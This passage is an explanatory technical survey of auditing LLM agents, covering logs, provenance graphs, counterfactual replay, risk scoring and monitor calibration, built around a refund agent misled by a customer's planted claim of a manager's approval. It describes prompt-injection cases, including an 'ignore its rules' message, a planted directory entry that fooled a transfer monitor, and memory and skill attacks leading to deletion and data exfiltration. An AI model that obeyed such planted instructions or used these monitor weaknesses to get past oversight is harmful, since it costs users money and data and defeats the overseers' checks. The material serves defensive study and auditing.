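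A run that pauses for a person has one trigger for the pause and another for the restart. In a version of the refund graph where employees can send a claim back for payment, a failed guard would start the review, and an employee's click would start the payment, perhaps a week later. The log should record both triggers and the employee's identity. Since the graph may change during the wait, every entry should include the graph's version. The software may also give the resumed part a new run ID, but a claim number that stays the same lets a reader connect the parts.

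A sub-agent that appears as a single span is harder to examine when another company runs it. If "decide" sent the customer's photographs to such an agent, the other company would hold the records of the model calls and searches behind the agent's answer. The shop could record what it sent, what came back, the sub-agent's version and an identifier for the inner trace, but it would need an agreement that lets its auditors read that trace.

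### Approvals and times in existing logs

Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, tested whether recorded runs contain enough to check rules about what must happen before a risky action. They replayed the runs through MonPoly, a program that checks a series of events against formulas in temporal logic, a formal language for order and time. No agent or model ran during the test. Their rule for deletions was

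□ ∀a (destructive(a) → ◆ approved(a)).

The square means "at every point in the run", and the diamond means "now or at some earlier point", so the formula requires an approval before any destructive action. Four similar rules covered switching off protections, making payments, sending data out and changing devices. In one recorded run, an agent searched a database, read an entry, called a tool named "confirm_for_deletion" and then deleted the entry. The monitor raised no alarm, because it counted the confirmation as an approval.

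Most runs had no such confirmation. The runs came from three public test sets for agent safety and security, and the AgentDojo runs used GPT-4o.

| Test set | Runs | Runs with an explicit approval | Real timestamps |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 6,899 | 0 | none |
| STAC | 483 | 6 (1.2%) | none |
| R-Judge | 571 | 2 (0.4%) | none |

As a result, the monitor could do little more than flag risky types of action. On AgentDojo it caught 70.1% of successful attacks, but it also flagged 36 of 123 harmless runs, because legitimate tasks also involve payments and emails. Kekatos and colleagues concede that a keyword list would have given the same verdicts.

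These are test sets, and the logs of working businesses may be better. Each AgentDojo run has only one user message, at the start, so the user can't approve what the agent proposes. STAC has longer conversations, but the user gave permission before the harmful step in only 3 of its 483 runs.

Kekatos and colleagues examined τ-bench, a set of customer-service conversations whose policy tells the agent to get confirmation before it changes anything. The user gave permission before the change in 1,039 of 1,980 runs (52.5%). None of the 26 tools in τ-bench records an approval, so the permission appears only in the conversation, and software has to recognise it from the wording.

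Recognising approvals by their wording would be dangerous for the refund agent, because a search for approval phrases could easily accept the customer's statement that a manager had agreed. Kekatos and colleagues found a similar weakness in a rule that flagged bank transfers to recipients who had not appeared in earlier account data. A single planted line, formatted as a directory entry, made the monitor accept the attacker's account in 94% of the transfers it had flagged. When they changed the monitor to accept only values returned by a lookup the agent had actually made, the planted line no longer worked, and the monitor detected as many attacks as before.

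A log should therefore link each tool result to the call that produced it. This would not have been enough in the refund case, because the customer's sentence came back from a genuine order lookup. The log would also have to show who wrote each part of the result and mark the notes as the customer's text.

Timestamps matter when permission expires. Since the test sets had none, Kekatos and colleagues wrote their own logs to test rules with time limits. Under a rule that consent lasts 24 hours, MonPoly allowed a data export made 12 hours after consent and flagged one made 48 hours after consent as a violation. In a log that records only the order of events, the two exports look the same.

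They propose twelve fields for every event: time, actor, tool, action, object, recipient, source, approval ID, session ID, the state before, the state after, and a "trust domain" for the origin of the data. The harness has all of these values when it calls a tool. The proposal leaves out the guard and the versions of the model and graph. A monitor can enforce many policies without the omitted fields, but a reviewer would need them to explain why a run took one branch rather than another.

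Shah and Kathrotia propose a fuller record, which the harness writes whenever content moves between the prompt, the run's history, the agent's memory and the outside world. It includes approvals and times, and links the pieces of text that went into a step to those that came out. They compared it with two simpler logs on 240 runs, half of which contained planted faults.

| Type of record | Faults caught | False alarms | Original faulty step found |
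|---|---|---|---|
| OpenTelemetry-style spans | 23.3% | 35.0% | 10.8% |
| Tool calls only | 16.7% | 0% | 16.7% |
| Full record | 98.3% | 0% | 98.3% |

Without the links between input and output, the record led to the right step in only 48.3% of the faulty runs, and without the fields for approvals and for the server's cache, it did so in 65.0%. Shah and Kathrotia designed the full record to expose the kinds of fault they planted, so the comparison favours it. They did not test it on live agents in production. Each record took up 524 bytes on average, with the full texts stored elsewhere, so saving storage space is a weak reason to leave these fields out.

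## Telling what triggered an action from what influenced it

The statement "the 'decide' node triggered the refund" can mean that the harness started issue_refund because "decide" had finished and the guard held. It can also mean that the shop would not have paid without the answer from "decide". The log shows why the harness started the payment, but it doesn't show whether the shop would have paid anyway, because a run without that answer never happened.

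A reader can work out on paper what ordinary code would have done with a different input. With a risk score of 0.70, for example, the guard would have sent the claim to an employee. But no formula gives the answer the model would have returned without the customer's note. The note influenced the answer if the answer would probably have been different without it, and someone has to run an experiment to find that out.

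*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) describes a similar agent that receives a message telling it to ignore its rules and issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund, pays, and writes a polite confirmation. Shah calls it a "category error" to blame the payment call, which only carried out the decision made in the previous step.

### The W3C model and its extension to agents

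A provenance graph can keep these meanings apart because each of its links has a type. The usual vocabulary for such graphs comes from *PROV-DM* (2013), a standard from the web standards body W3C. It has three basic types of node. An entity is a thing such as a document, a data file or a payment record. W3C defines an activity as something that occurs over a period of time and acts on or with entities. An agent is a person, organisation or program that bears responsibility for an activity or an entity. "Agent" is much broader here than in "AI agent" and includes the customer who wrote the note.

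The links have names such as "used", "was generated by", "was derived from" and "was attributed to". In the refund run, the call to lookup_order generated a copy of the order, and the model call in "decide" used that copy. The graph can also attribute the note to the customer and the rest of the order to the shop.

*PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) adds types for AI agents, tool runs, model calls, prompts and responses. Some agent frameworks already record prompts and responses, but usually apart from the rest of the work, so a reader can't trace a bad response into the data that later steps made from it. In PROV-AGENT, a model call is an activity that uses a prompt and a particular model to generate a response. The tool run that relied on the call "was informed by" it. The resulting decision is an entity that later steps can use like any other data. Developers create this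 record by adding one line above each tool's code and passing model calls through a wrapper.

Souza and colleagues use the example of a metal 3D printer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the US. For each layer of a part, sensors measure the print, a physics model predicts how possible control decisions would affect later layers, and another program scores the predictions. An agent passes the scores to GPT-4o, which picks a control decision. Each decision feeds into the next, so one bad choice can affect many layers. With the graph, an engineer can trace a decision back to the response, the prompt, the scores, the sensor data and the previous decision. The evaluation is preliminary. The live connection between the sensors and the simulation was unfinished, and Souza and colleagues did not test whether tracing decisions this way leads to the true source of an error.

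The graph is meant to show how an agent's decision influenced the rest of the work, but it can only show which later steps received that decision. If a model call took ten scores and one earlier decision as inputs, the graph has eleven links of the same type, even if the model would have picked the same setting without ten of those inputs.

### Nine relations and three origins

Wang and colleagues distinguish what was merely present from what had an effect. They define nine relations and group them into four families by the evidence needed to establish each relation.

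| Family | Relation | When it holds | In the refund run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support | support | one item's content, taken as true, justifies a claim or a step | a photograph of a cracked screen supports "the item is damaged" |
| | contradict | two contents cannot both be true | a manager's denial contradicts the note |
| | invalidate | a later item with enough authority makes an earlier one unusable | the shop's finding that the claim broke its policy invalidates "eligible" |
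| Derivation | derive | one content is a transformation of another | a summary of the order derives from the order |
| Causal dependence | trigger | something caused a step to happen at all | the guard's result triggers issue_refund |
| | depend on | a step would have behaved differently without something | the model call may depend on the note |
| Procedure | use | the harness supplied an item to a step | the model call used the prompt |
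| | generate | a step produced an item | the model call generated "eligible" |
| | update | a new version replaced an old one in the same place | the refund status went from "none" to "paid" |

Order in time is deliberately not among them, and appears only as a timestamp on each item.

Every link is also instrumented, inferred or declared, depending on its origin. The harness records instrumented links as it works, and "use" and "generate" links are always of this kind. Inferred links are judgments that a person or a model makes afterwards. "Depend on" links are always inferred, because establishing them takes a replay or a similar test. Declared links are the weakest, because the agent asserts them itself, for example when it cites a source. The refund model's statement that damage was its reason is a declared link.

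With a control graph, some links between steps can be recorded instead of inferred. When the harness starts a step because a guard condition was met, it records that condition as the trigger. In a free loop, where the model chooses each action, the model might read an order and then call the payment tool, and an auditor has to infer what prompted the call.

### Back from the payment

A reader who starts at the refund and follows the links backwards would find this chain:

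1. The tool call in issue_refund generated payment P-90418.
2. The guard triggered that call, after testing the answer "eligible" and the score 0.20.
3. The model call in "decide" generated the answer, and assess_risk generated the score.
4. The model call used a prompt that contained the shop's instructions, the claim and the order with its notes.
5. The call to lookup_order generated the copy of the order, and the customer had written the sentence about the manager.

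The harness can log all of this except the customer's authorship, which has to come from the shop's order system. The chain forks at the prompt, where every item has the same "use" link to the model call, so the log gives no reason to suspect the note more than the claim or the instructions.

Even if a later test finds that the answer depended on the note, the note would still not support the answer. Wang and colleagues test for support by having someone read two pieces of content, accept one as true and judge whether it justifies the other. The model's reason was that the item was damaged, and a manager's approval, even a real one, is not evidence of damage.

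Whether the note supports the bare verdict "eligible" depends on how the graph describes the note. If the graph records "A manager has approved this refund", the note might justify the verdict, because the test takes contents as true. If it records "The customer states that a manager has approved this refund", the note justifies very little until someone checks the claim. The graph should therefore store each statement with its author. Evidence can also support a verdict without influencing it. For example, photographs might prove the damage even though the model would have answered "eligible" without them.

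### Replay

Replay tests for influence by running a recorded step again with one thing altered. In Shah's notation, the agent at step k is in a state sₖ, which includes the whole prompt, and draws its action from a probability distribution, aₖ ~ π(· | sₖ). Removing the note changes the state and may change that distribution. The quantity of interest is

effect = P(eligible | recorded prompt) − P(eligible | prompt without the note).

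For the refund claim, the test would go like this:

1. Load the state saved just before "decide".
2. Rebuild the recorded prompt, and make a copy without the sentence about the manager.
3. Send each version 20 times to the same model with the same settings, alternating between them.
4. Count the "eligible" answers, and stop each run before it reaches issue_refund.

Suppose the model answers "eligible" in 17 of 20 runs with the note and in 4 of 20 without it. The rates are 0.85 and 0.20, so the difference is 0.65. Its standard error is

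√(0.85 × 0.15 / 20 + 0.20 × 0.80 / 20) ≈ 0.120,

and 1.96 standard errors on either side give an approximate 95% interval of 0.42 to 0.89. The formula is rough for samples this small. A method based on Wilson intervals, which behave better with few runs, gives about 0.35 to 0.80. Either way, the note had a large effect.

This difference is an average over many possible answers, while an auditor wants to know whether the note changed the outcome for one payment. The two rates still give a minimum probability that it did. Suppose the rates are exact and each run is the outcome of a particular set of random draws. Then 85% of the possible draws lead to "eligible" with the note, and only 20% do without it. So of every 85 draws that lead to "eligible" with the note, at least 65, or 76%, must lead to a different answer without it. On these invented figures, the note probably made the difference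 to this payment. Chance also played a small part, since the same prompt would have sent the claim to an employee 15% of the time.

Deleting a sentence also shortens the prompt, which might affect the answer by itself. A stricter test replaces the sentence with harmless text of the same length, such as a delivery instruction. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) lists this among four ways to alter an agent's history. Another keeps the words but attributes them to a different source. For example, the shop could move the sentence from the customer's notes to a field for its own approvals. If the model answered "eligible" equally often in both cases, it would be treating a customer's statement like a manager's approval.

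Comparing past claims would take less work than running replays, but finding a note about a manager in 85% of wrongly paid claims would mean little if 85% of all claims contained one. Pakhomov and Nijkamp ran into this problem in a set of tests that attack agents. Responses from services carried 84.9% of the successful attacks, but 84.6% of all the tasks they could label used that route. They argue that anyone who says an agent failed because of something in its history should have rerun the agent with that part changed, or should use a method that others have checked against such runs.

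### Replaying several steps

The refund test needs only one node, but testing whether a different action would have made the whole run succeed requires the agent to continue from the altered step. In *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026), agents handle refunds, recalls and stock in a simulated shop. The software re-executes the recorded actions up to the chosen step and checks that every result matches the original byte for byte. It then substitutes one action and lets the agent finish the task five times. It also does this five times with the agent's original action and subtracts that success rate from the new action's, to correct for failures the agent would have avoided on a second try anyway.

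Recorded tool results soon stop being useful in such a test because the agent makes different requests in the altered run, so a long replay needs a working copy of the outside world. In *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026), researchers removed a web agent's chosen action from its list of options and ran the agent again. One step later, the agent chose the same action as in the original run only 28.1% of the time.

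Later steps also bring their own randomness. Mahale (2026), in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, shows the consequences with an invented chain of four steps, A to D, that each take the value 0 or 1. A and C have no effect on the result. B stands for a retrieval and is a coin toss. D copies B with probability 0.9 and otherwise does the opposite. The result is

y = ½B + ½D.

In a run where B and D are both 1, y is also 1. If an analyst redraws B and lets D follow, the average result is 0.5, an effect of −0.5. But if the analyst redraws A and reruns every later step, B is redrawn too. The average is again 0.5, so A appears to matter as much as B.

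One remedy is to reuse the original random draws in the later steps. A's effect is then 0 and B's is still −0.5. B's effect is −0.25 when D is also held at 1, so half of it is direct and half goes through D. A step can still influence the result when its measured effect is zero. In about one run in ten, D does the opposite of B. Changing B then has equal and opposite effects on the result, one direct and one through D, so its total effect is zero.

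Shah deals with the randomness differently, by looking for the latest step at which a fresh draw could still change the outcome. In 60 simulated runs of Mahale's chain, that step was always D, while B had the largest effect with the original draws in 52 of them. An auditor who reports "the step that caused the payment" therefore has to say whether this means the step where the result became final, here D, or the step that contributed most to it, usually B.

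### What can spoil the comparison

Because of random sampling, running each version once would fail to show the note's effect 32% of the time if the action rates are 0.85 and 0.20. Some runs are too unstable even for repeated tests. Canale and Soulis replayed 143 runs without changing any action and kept only the 103 that nearly always ended the same way.

A researcher who controls the sampling can also reuse its random numbers to estimate what an agent would have done in the same run with a different prompt, as *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?* (2026) does. Mahale compared methods of reuse on two simulated sets of token probabilities that differed by 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1. The best method picked the same token from both sets 82% of the time. A simpler one did so between 0.4% and 63% of the time, depending mostly on how many tokens there were to choose from.

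**Numerical differences.** A model can answer the same request differently even at temperature zero, where it always picks its most probable token. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, reports that 1,000 identical requests at temperature zero gave 80 different answers. The answers matched for the first 102 tokens and then began to diverge. A server processes many users' requests together, and the size of the group changes the order in which the server adds numbers. Because each addition involves rounding, a different order can slightly change the result, which can change which of two nearly tied tokens the model picks. When the company rewrote the calculations so that group size no longer affected the results, all 1,000 answers were the same.

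This repair slows the server. In *LLM-42* (2026), a server produced 845 tokens a second for ten ordinary requests. When an eleventh request needed a repeatable answer, the whole group had to use the slower calculations, and the total fell to about 415. LLM-42's own method checks and redoes only the requests that need to be repeatable, and its overhead is roughly proportional to their share of the traffic, according to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026). *CoRun* (2026) uses padding instead and produced identical results for 32 prompts on three models, whether each prompt ran alone or in a group of 32. Those answers had at most eight tokens, far fewer than the 102 generated before the answers diverged in the earlier experiment. But the probabilities of the chosen tokens also matched exactly, which is stronger evidence than matching words.

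Factors other than group size can also cause differences. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) sent every request alone and still found differences when the server reused its cache for the beginning of a prompt. It also cites a study in which benchmark scores differed by up to 16.6 points when only the software running the model changed.

These differences matter less for the refund test because it compares two rates, and numerical noise affects both versions of the prompt alike if the shop alternates between them on the same system. The shop needs exact repetition only to reproduce the original answer token by token. It would then have to pay for repeatable calculations on its live traffic, because making only the replay repeatable can't recover an answer that depended on other customers' requests.

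According to *The Trace Is the State* (2026), a rerun is exact when the trace contains everything that affects what follows. Pakhomov and Nijkamp showed that a snapshot can easily omit some of this information. They saved and restored 24 states of a test environment in which tools failed at random, with no language model involved. The snapshots had identical hashes, and five copies of each state always agreed with one another. But the copies differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when they failed 20% of the time, because the snapshot lacked the current position in the sequence of random numbers. Saving that position too eliminated every difference.

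The differences never changed the final grade in this experiment, so checking only the outcomes would have missed them. Comparing copies with one another would have missed them too. The shop should therefore compare its unaltered replays with the original run. If the recorded prompt gave "eligible" only once in 20 tries, the original answer could have been a rare draw, but the shop should first suspect that its replay was missing something.

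Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, point out that a random seed cannot keep a database row or a web page from changing. The shop can avoid this problem in "decide" by using the saved result of lookup_order instead of calling it again. It can do less about changes to the model. If the provider has retired the version that approved the refund, a replay on its successor shows only how the successor reacts to the note. Mahale would accept a replay as exact only on the same hardware and software versions, which a customer of a hosted model usually can't secure.

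Replaying a decision to learn why an agent acted should not repeat irreversible actions. A shop that reruns a refund decision 40 times, for example, should not pay the customer 40 times. Shah uses mock tools and leaves real tools with side effects out of scope. The refund graph is easy to replay safely because its "decide" node only returns an answer, so the shop can rerun it without touching the payment system. If the same node could also send emails or run shell commands, each replay would need an isolated copy of those systems.

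**Inputs that can each produce the result alone.** Suppose the shop also uses an outside service to examine photographs, and on another claim the service wrongly reports that an item is destroyed. The prompt now contains the report and a note about a manager. Twenty invented runs of each combination give:

| Prompt contains | "Eligible" answers out of 20 |
|---|---|
| note and report | 19 |
| note only | 18 |
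| report only | 18 |
| neither | 2 |

Removing either input alone lowers the rate by only 0.05, but removing both lowers it by 0.85, so testing one input at a time would wrongly rule out both.

The Shapley value, a rule from game theory, splits the joint effect among the inputs by averaging what each one adds over all the orders in which they could have been added. The note adds 0.80 if it comes first and 0.05 if it comes second, so its share is 0.425. The report has the same share, and the two add up to 0.85. The rule also handles a failure that needs two faults at once, where removing either one prevents the failure, so each looks fully responsible. In a simulated case of this kind, Shah's estimates for the two faults were 0.44 and 0.45, which add up to 0.89, close to the correct total of 0.91.

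The number of model calls needed to test every combination grows quickly. Ten inputs have 1,024 combinations, so running each one 20 times would take 20,480 calls. Shah therefore samples some of the orders. The equal split is also a convention, so it does not show that a customer's false statement and a supplier's mistake deserve equal blame.

### Provenance and responsibility

Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance*, argue that nobody can properly assign responsibility for harm by an agent without provenance records. Harm can come from a combination of parts that each passed a safety review, and each supplier can then blame another. They want the records to measure each party's causal contribution and connect it to the events of the run and to what the party could have known. They also want the records to be available early enough for someone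 to stop the run.

They define the contribution of a party p to a harm ω in a run τ as

κ(p, ω, τ) = Pr[ω | τ] − Pr[ω | τ₋ₚ],

where τ₋ₚ is the same run with that party's relevant decisions removed or neutralised. This is the kind of difference that replay estimates. In the 480-dollar case, where the payment turned on the model's answer, the contribution of the customer's note would be 0.65. A party is responsible in proportion to its contribution, but only for harm that a reasonably informed actor in its position could have foreseen. Any remaining share goes to institutions that could have closed the gap, for instance through standards or monitoring.

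The definition rightly requires a counterfactual. Wang and colleagues likewise class claims of responsibility as inferred, because a log can show that a sub-agent sent a message but not that the outcome depended on it. But the formula works badly when either of two causes could produce the harm on its own. In the photograph case, the customer and the outside service each have a contribution of only 0.05. If both contributions were zero, the formula would assign all the responsibility to the institutions.

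Hu and colleagues also overstate how necessary these records are. Their own scheme falls back on just identifying the parties when provenance is incomplete. And a shop can accept responsibility for every refund its agent pays without measuring anyone's share.

Their proof of concept instead tests whether trained programs can read an agent's log step by step and warn if the run is about to fail. It uses four public test sets that include web navigation and customer service. The programs did much better than random guessing or a language model without special training. One version reduces the log to a small state machine that people can read. On the web tasks, its states include an early return to the home page, with a failure risk of 0.857, and productive backtracking, with a risk of 0.085.

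Hu and colleagues take this as preliminary evidence that causal contribution can be estimated during a run. The programs estimate the probability of failure given the run so far, which is at most the first term of the formula. The trial didn't estimate the second term, because nobody removed a party's decisions and ran the agent again. A warning state, such as a problem still unsolved near the end of a customer-service run, may predict failure only because the run is already failing.

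Hu and colleagues also used their judgement to link a warning to a responsible party. They trace a misaligned search query to the developer of the search skill, who they think should have limited what the skill retrieves. To support that, they would have to run the same task with those limits and see whether the agent succeeded.

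## Risk scores and tags recorded at each step

A shop that handles 10,000 refund claims can't replay them all to find the ones that went wrong. Risk scores and risk tags (labels that each name a kind of risk) help it choose which runs to examine. The harness can also act on a score during the run, as the guard in front of the refund does.

### What to score, and what does the scoring

In the refund run, the harness could score the claim when it arrives, the payment before it goes out, the payment system's reply, or the whole path from intake to payment. Scoring the reply comes too late to stop the payment, but it can still limit the damage if, for instance, the reply shows that the money went out twice.

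The simplest way to score risk is with fixed rules. *NEXUS* (Hossain, Nipu and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that applies nine of them to an agent's plan before any tool runs. One rule fires when a step needs a permission the agent lacks, and another when text from an outside source drives a privileged operation. Each violation has a severity from low to critical. Anyone can recompute the result, but a rule catches only the problems its writer anticipated.

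NEXUS includes a small classifier, trained on labelled examples, that turns nine features of a plan, such as its length and whether any step is irreversible, into a risk score from 0 to 1. On 128 test plans, NEXUS's rules alone caught 94.2% of the unsafe ones, while the classifier alone caught only 37.9%. The classifier was more useful for choosing a response. When exactly one critical rule fired, NEXUS blocked the plan if the score was 0.75 or more and otherwise asked the user to confirm it. This raised the share of plans that received the correct response, out of four possible responses, from 36.7% to 64.1%.

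A language model can also act as a judge. *AgentTrust* (2026) prompts the judge to rate data exposure, effects on the system, risk to credentials, scope creep and reversibility, then give a verdict, a confidence from 0 to 1 and a short reason. A judge can assess a tool that no rule covers, but it is slower than rules and reads the same text that may have misled the agent.

The agent's own risk estimate is easy to get, since the model can add a number to its answer, but it is a weak basis for a guard. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) cites evidence that training on human feedback can make a model overstate its confidence more. *ProbGuard* (2026) found such estimates unstable and got better-calibrated ones from the probabilities of the tokens the model might produce. If the refund model treated the customer's note as evidence that a manager had agreed, its risk estimate would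 probably fall too.

### Tags and the tests behind them

A tag is useful only if two reviewers would apply it to the same steps, so each one needs a test.

| Tag | Test | In the refund run |
|---|---|---|
| untrusted input | Could an outsider have written or altered any text the step received? | "decide": yes, the claim and the notes |
| irreversible action | Would undoing the step need the help of someone outside the shop? | issue_refund: yes, the customer would have to return the money |
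| unverified approval | Does the text mention a permission that the approval record lacks? | "decide": yes |
| high value | Is the amount above the shop's limit, say 250 dollars? | issue_refund: yes |
| skipped check | Did the run reach the action without a required step? | no |

Input counts as untrusted if an attacker could plausibly write or alter it. This test follows Anthropic's *Zero risk isn't the job*, a guide for security chiefs.

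*StepGuard* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that a run can contain a source of risk and still be safe if the agent recognises the risk and handles it correctly. A tag alone therefore does not show that a run was unsafe. Every refund claim would carry the tag "untrusted input", because customers write the claims. An unverified approval followed by an irreversible payment of 480 dollars is much rarer and worth reviewing.

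The harness can assign most of these tags from facts it already has, but "unverified approval" requires something that can interpret the notes. Models do badly at finer distinctions. In *AgentDoG* (2026), the best of eight models correctly identified the source of the risk in 82.0% of unsafe runs, but none correctly identified how the agent had failed in more than 32.4%.

The harness needs to store each score with its threshold, the scorer's version and the evidence the scorer read. Suppose the shop replaces its scorer in July and the new one gives the 480-dollar claim 0.45. An auditor who has only the new scorer might conclude that the harness ignored its guard. With the old version and the saved evidence, the auditor can reproduce the original score of 0.20. The record also needs a separate value for a missing score, because storing it as zero would make the run look safe. In *JEV as a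 Judge for Agent Trace Security*, Wang and Gao (2026) had five models rate agent runs from 1 to 5, and one model returned no valid verdict on 41% of the runs.

### Combining the scores of several steps

In the refund run, the harness gave the claim a risk score of 0.05, the order with its notes 0.10 and the proposed refund 0.20, and assess_risk kept the highest. The shop paid automatically because 0.20 is below the threshold of 0.30.

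Suppose instead that each score is the chance of a separate harm and that the harms are independent. The chance of at least one is then

1 − 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.80 = 0.316,

and the claim goes to an employee. The scores and the threshold are the same as before, so the record should also include the formula that combined them.

Independence is doubtful here, because a customer who lies in the claim is more likely to lie in the notes. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) uses the product formula only for independent steps. Without independence, the chance of at least one harm is still at least the highest of the separate chances, 0.20, and at most their sum, 0.35. The threshold lies between these limits, so the three scores alone aren't enough to determine whether the claim should have gone to an employee. The scores may also be three estimates of one event, "this refund breaks the shop's policy".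 In that case neither the product formula nor the sum is right, and the shop would do better to fit a model to its past claims with all three scores as inputs.

The product formula also gives longer runs higher risk scores. Twenty steps at 0.02 each give 0.33, so a long run of nearly harmless steps would go to an employee. False flags also become more likely as a run gets longer. *DreamGuard* (2026) counts a run as unsafe in its tests if the guard flags any step. A guard that wrongly flags 1% of harmless steps, with independent errors, would flag 26% of harmless 30-step runs. Taking the maximum has the opposite fault, because ten steps at 0.20 score the same as one.

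### Harm that no single step reveals

Sometimes every step has a low score because the harm lies in the sequence. In an example from Hossain and colleagues, an agent reads a sensitive file, summarises it and sends the contents to an outside address. The last step looks like an ordinary network request, and a monitor that judged each turn separately allowed it. When the researchers gave the monitor a memory of the sensitive items already exposed, the permissions used, the unsafe attempts and the cost so far, it caught all 95 harmful sessions instead of none, with no false alarms in 25 harmless ones. But the researchers wrote these sessions themselves, around patterns much like the ones the memory tracks, so real sessions would be harder.

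He, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Suspicious Steps*, studied attacks that use only ordinary system tools. They tried nine measures of single steps with three models, and the best reached an AUC of 73.5%. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so guessing gives 50%. They then had models score each run on whether the agent stayed within its role, pursued the goal and had evidence for its actions. The AUC rose to between 97% and 99%, because the models could now compare the agent's actions with the task the user had authorised, which they could not do from a single step.

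### Agent-BOM: judging a whole path

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents*, turn the whole run into a graph and apply rules to paths through it. They call the graph Agent-BOM, after the bill of materials that lists the parts of a product, and write it as

B = (A, V, E, α),

where A is the set of agents, V the nodes, E the links, and α a function that attaches attributes such as a text's source, its trust level and whether the user confirmed an action. The nodes form two layers.

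| Layer | What it holds | Main node types |
|---|---|---|
| static capability | what the agent has available before or across runs | agent, code, model, prompt, tool, skill, long-term memory |
| runtime semantic | what arises during a run | external input, goal, context, reasoning, decision, action, observation |

Links join nodes within each layer, connect a decision or action to the tools and memories it uses, and connect one agent to another. An audit rule consists of an entry point, a trace backwards, a trace forwards and a set of conditions. Applied to the refund, such a rule would work like this:

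1. The entry point is a statement about a manager's approval that nobody has verified.
2. The backward trace leads to the customer, an untrusted source.
3. The forward trace leads through the answer "eligible" to a payment that no employee confirmed.
4. The path meets all the conditions, so the rule reports an abuse of trust.

The result is a named violation together with its path, which a reviewer can inspect more easily than a number.

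Li and colleagues wrote ten rules, one for each of the main agent risks listed by OWASP, a software security nonprofit. They ran OpenClaw, an agent program that can read files, run tools and send email, with GPT-5 as the model, and collected the data with a plugin. They staged four attacks that together covered the ten risks. In one, the attacker disguised a command to delete the agent's workspace as a maintenance rule. The agent saved it in long-term memory, retrieved it in a later session and ran it. The graph connected the deletion to the original message. The other attacks used a weather skill that secretly sent out private data, an altered message that changed the roles in a team of agents, and a forged instruction to send email without asking the user. The rules reconstructed the chain of events in all four attacks.

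Li and colleagues report no error rates, so these cases don't show how often the rules would flag a harmless run. They acknowledge that missing logs can produce partial paths. Several of their rules also require the suspicious text to have caused the later decision, and a path in the graph can't show that without a replay.

### Calibration

A scorer is calibrated if about 20% of the cases it scores at 0.20 go wrong, about 50% of those at 0.50, and so on. The usual measure is the expected calibration error. To calculate it, an analyst groups cases by score, finds the gap between each group's average score and the share of its cases that went wrong, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size. If 35 of 100 claims scored near 0.20 broke the shop's policy, that group's gap would be about 0.15. Hossain and colleagues reduced their classifier's calibration error from 0.085 to 0.013 with Platt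 scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve from raw scores to observed outcomes.

A classifier can be accurate without being well calibrated. In *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), Qwen3Guard and WildGuard were two of the strongest classifiers but gave less reliable probabilities than a lesser-known classifier built on a different method. Conversely, if 0.5% of claims are harmful, a scorer that gives every claim 0.005 is perfectly calibrated but useless for deciding which claims are harmful.

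Calibration also depends on the mix of cases. In the test set of Hossain and colleagues, 103 of the 128 plans were unsafe, which no shop would see among its refunds. Suppose a scorer is calibrated on a set in which half the cases are harmful. A score of 0.20 there means odds of 1 to 4. If only 0.5% of the shop's claims are harmful, the odds before scoring are 1 to 199 instead of 1 to 1, so the odds after scoring are

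1/4 × 1/199 ≈ 0.0013.

About one in 800 claims with a risk score near 0.20 would go wrong, not one in five, if the shop's harmful and harmless claims each resemble those in the test set. Recalibrating on the shop's own outcomes is safer but takes many cases. If 20 of 100 claims near 0.20 went wrong, the 95% interval for the true rate would still run from 13% to 29%.

### Why most flags can be wrong

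Flags are also less reliable when harm is rare. Suppose 50 of the shop's 10,000 runs are harmful, and a scorer flags 90% of the harmful runs and 5% of the rest. It flags 45 harmful runs and about 498 harmless ones, so its precision, the share of its flags that are right, is only about 8%. On a test set in which half the runs were harmful, the same scorer's precision would be about 95%. Its recall, the share of harmful runs it catches, would be 90% in both cases.

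Wang and Gao tested five judges on 5,219 recorded runs from four test sets. One of them, JEV, returns only fixed-format answers with probabilities, while the others also write out their reasons. Precision and recall in the table are averages over the four sets, counting only runs with a valid verdict.

| Judge | Precision | Recall | Runs without a valid verdict | Cost of 1,000 verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
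| JEV | 77.1% | 79.2% | 4.5% | $0.20 |
| GLM-5.2 | 91.9% | 64.1% | 5.6% | $14.89 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 51.6% | 75.6% | 0.1% | $1.32 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 93.3% | 49.4% | 41.2% | $8.36 |
| Qwen3-Next | 92.0% | 37.2% | 5.6% | $4.89 |

JEV's precision was 92.6% on a set where about half the runs were harmful, but 54.7% on a second set where 22% were harmful. The lower base rate explains only part of the difference, because Wang and Gao's figures imply that JEV also wrongly flagged about 17% of harmless runs in the second set, compared with 7.5% in the first. The judges also did worse on runs of more than 16 steps, but many of these came from the harder second set, so length may not be the reason.

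### Tests on single steps

Judging one tool call before it runs differs from judging a finished run. In *ToolSafe*, Mou, Xue and colleagues (2026) labelled individual calls, including 1,220 from AgentDojo, of which 352 were unsafe. GPT-4o caught every unsafe call but flagged about 62% of the safe ones. Qwen3Guard, which was designed to check text rather than actions, caught 1.7% of the unsafe calls. Its accuracy was still 70.6%, higher than GPT-4o's 55.7%, because most of the calls were safe. A program that always answered "safe" would have scored 71.1%. A guard that Mou and colleagues trained for the task caught 89.5% of the unsafe calls and had an accuracy of 91.7%.

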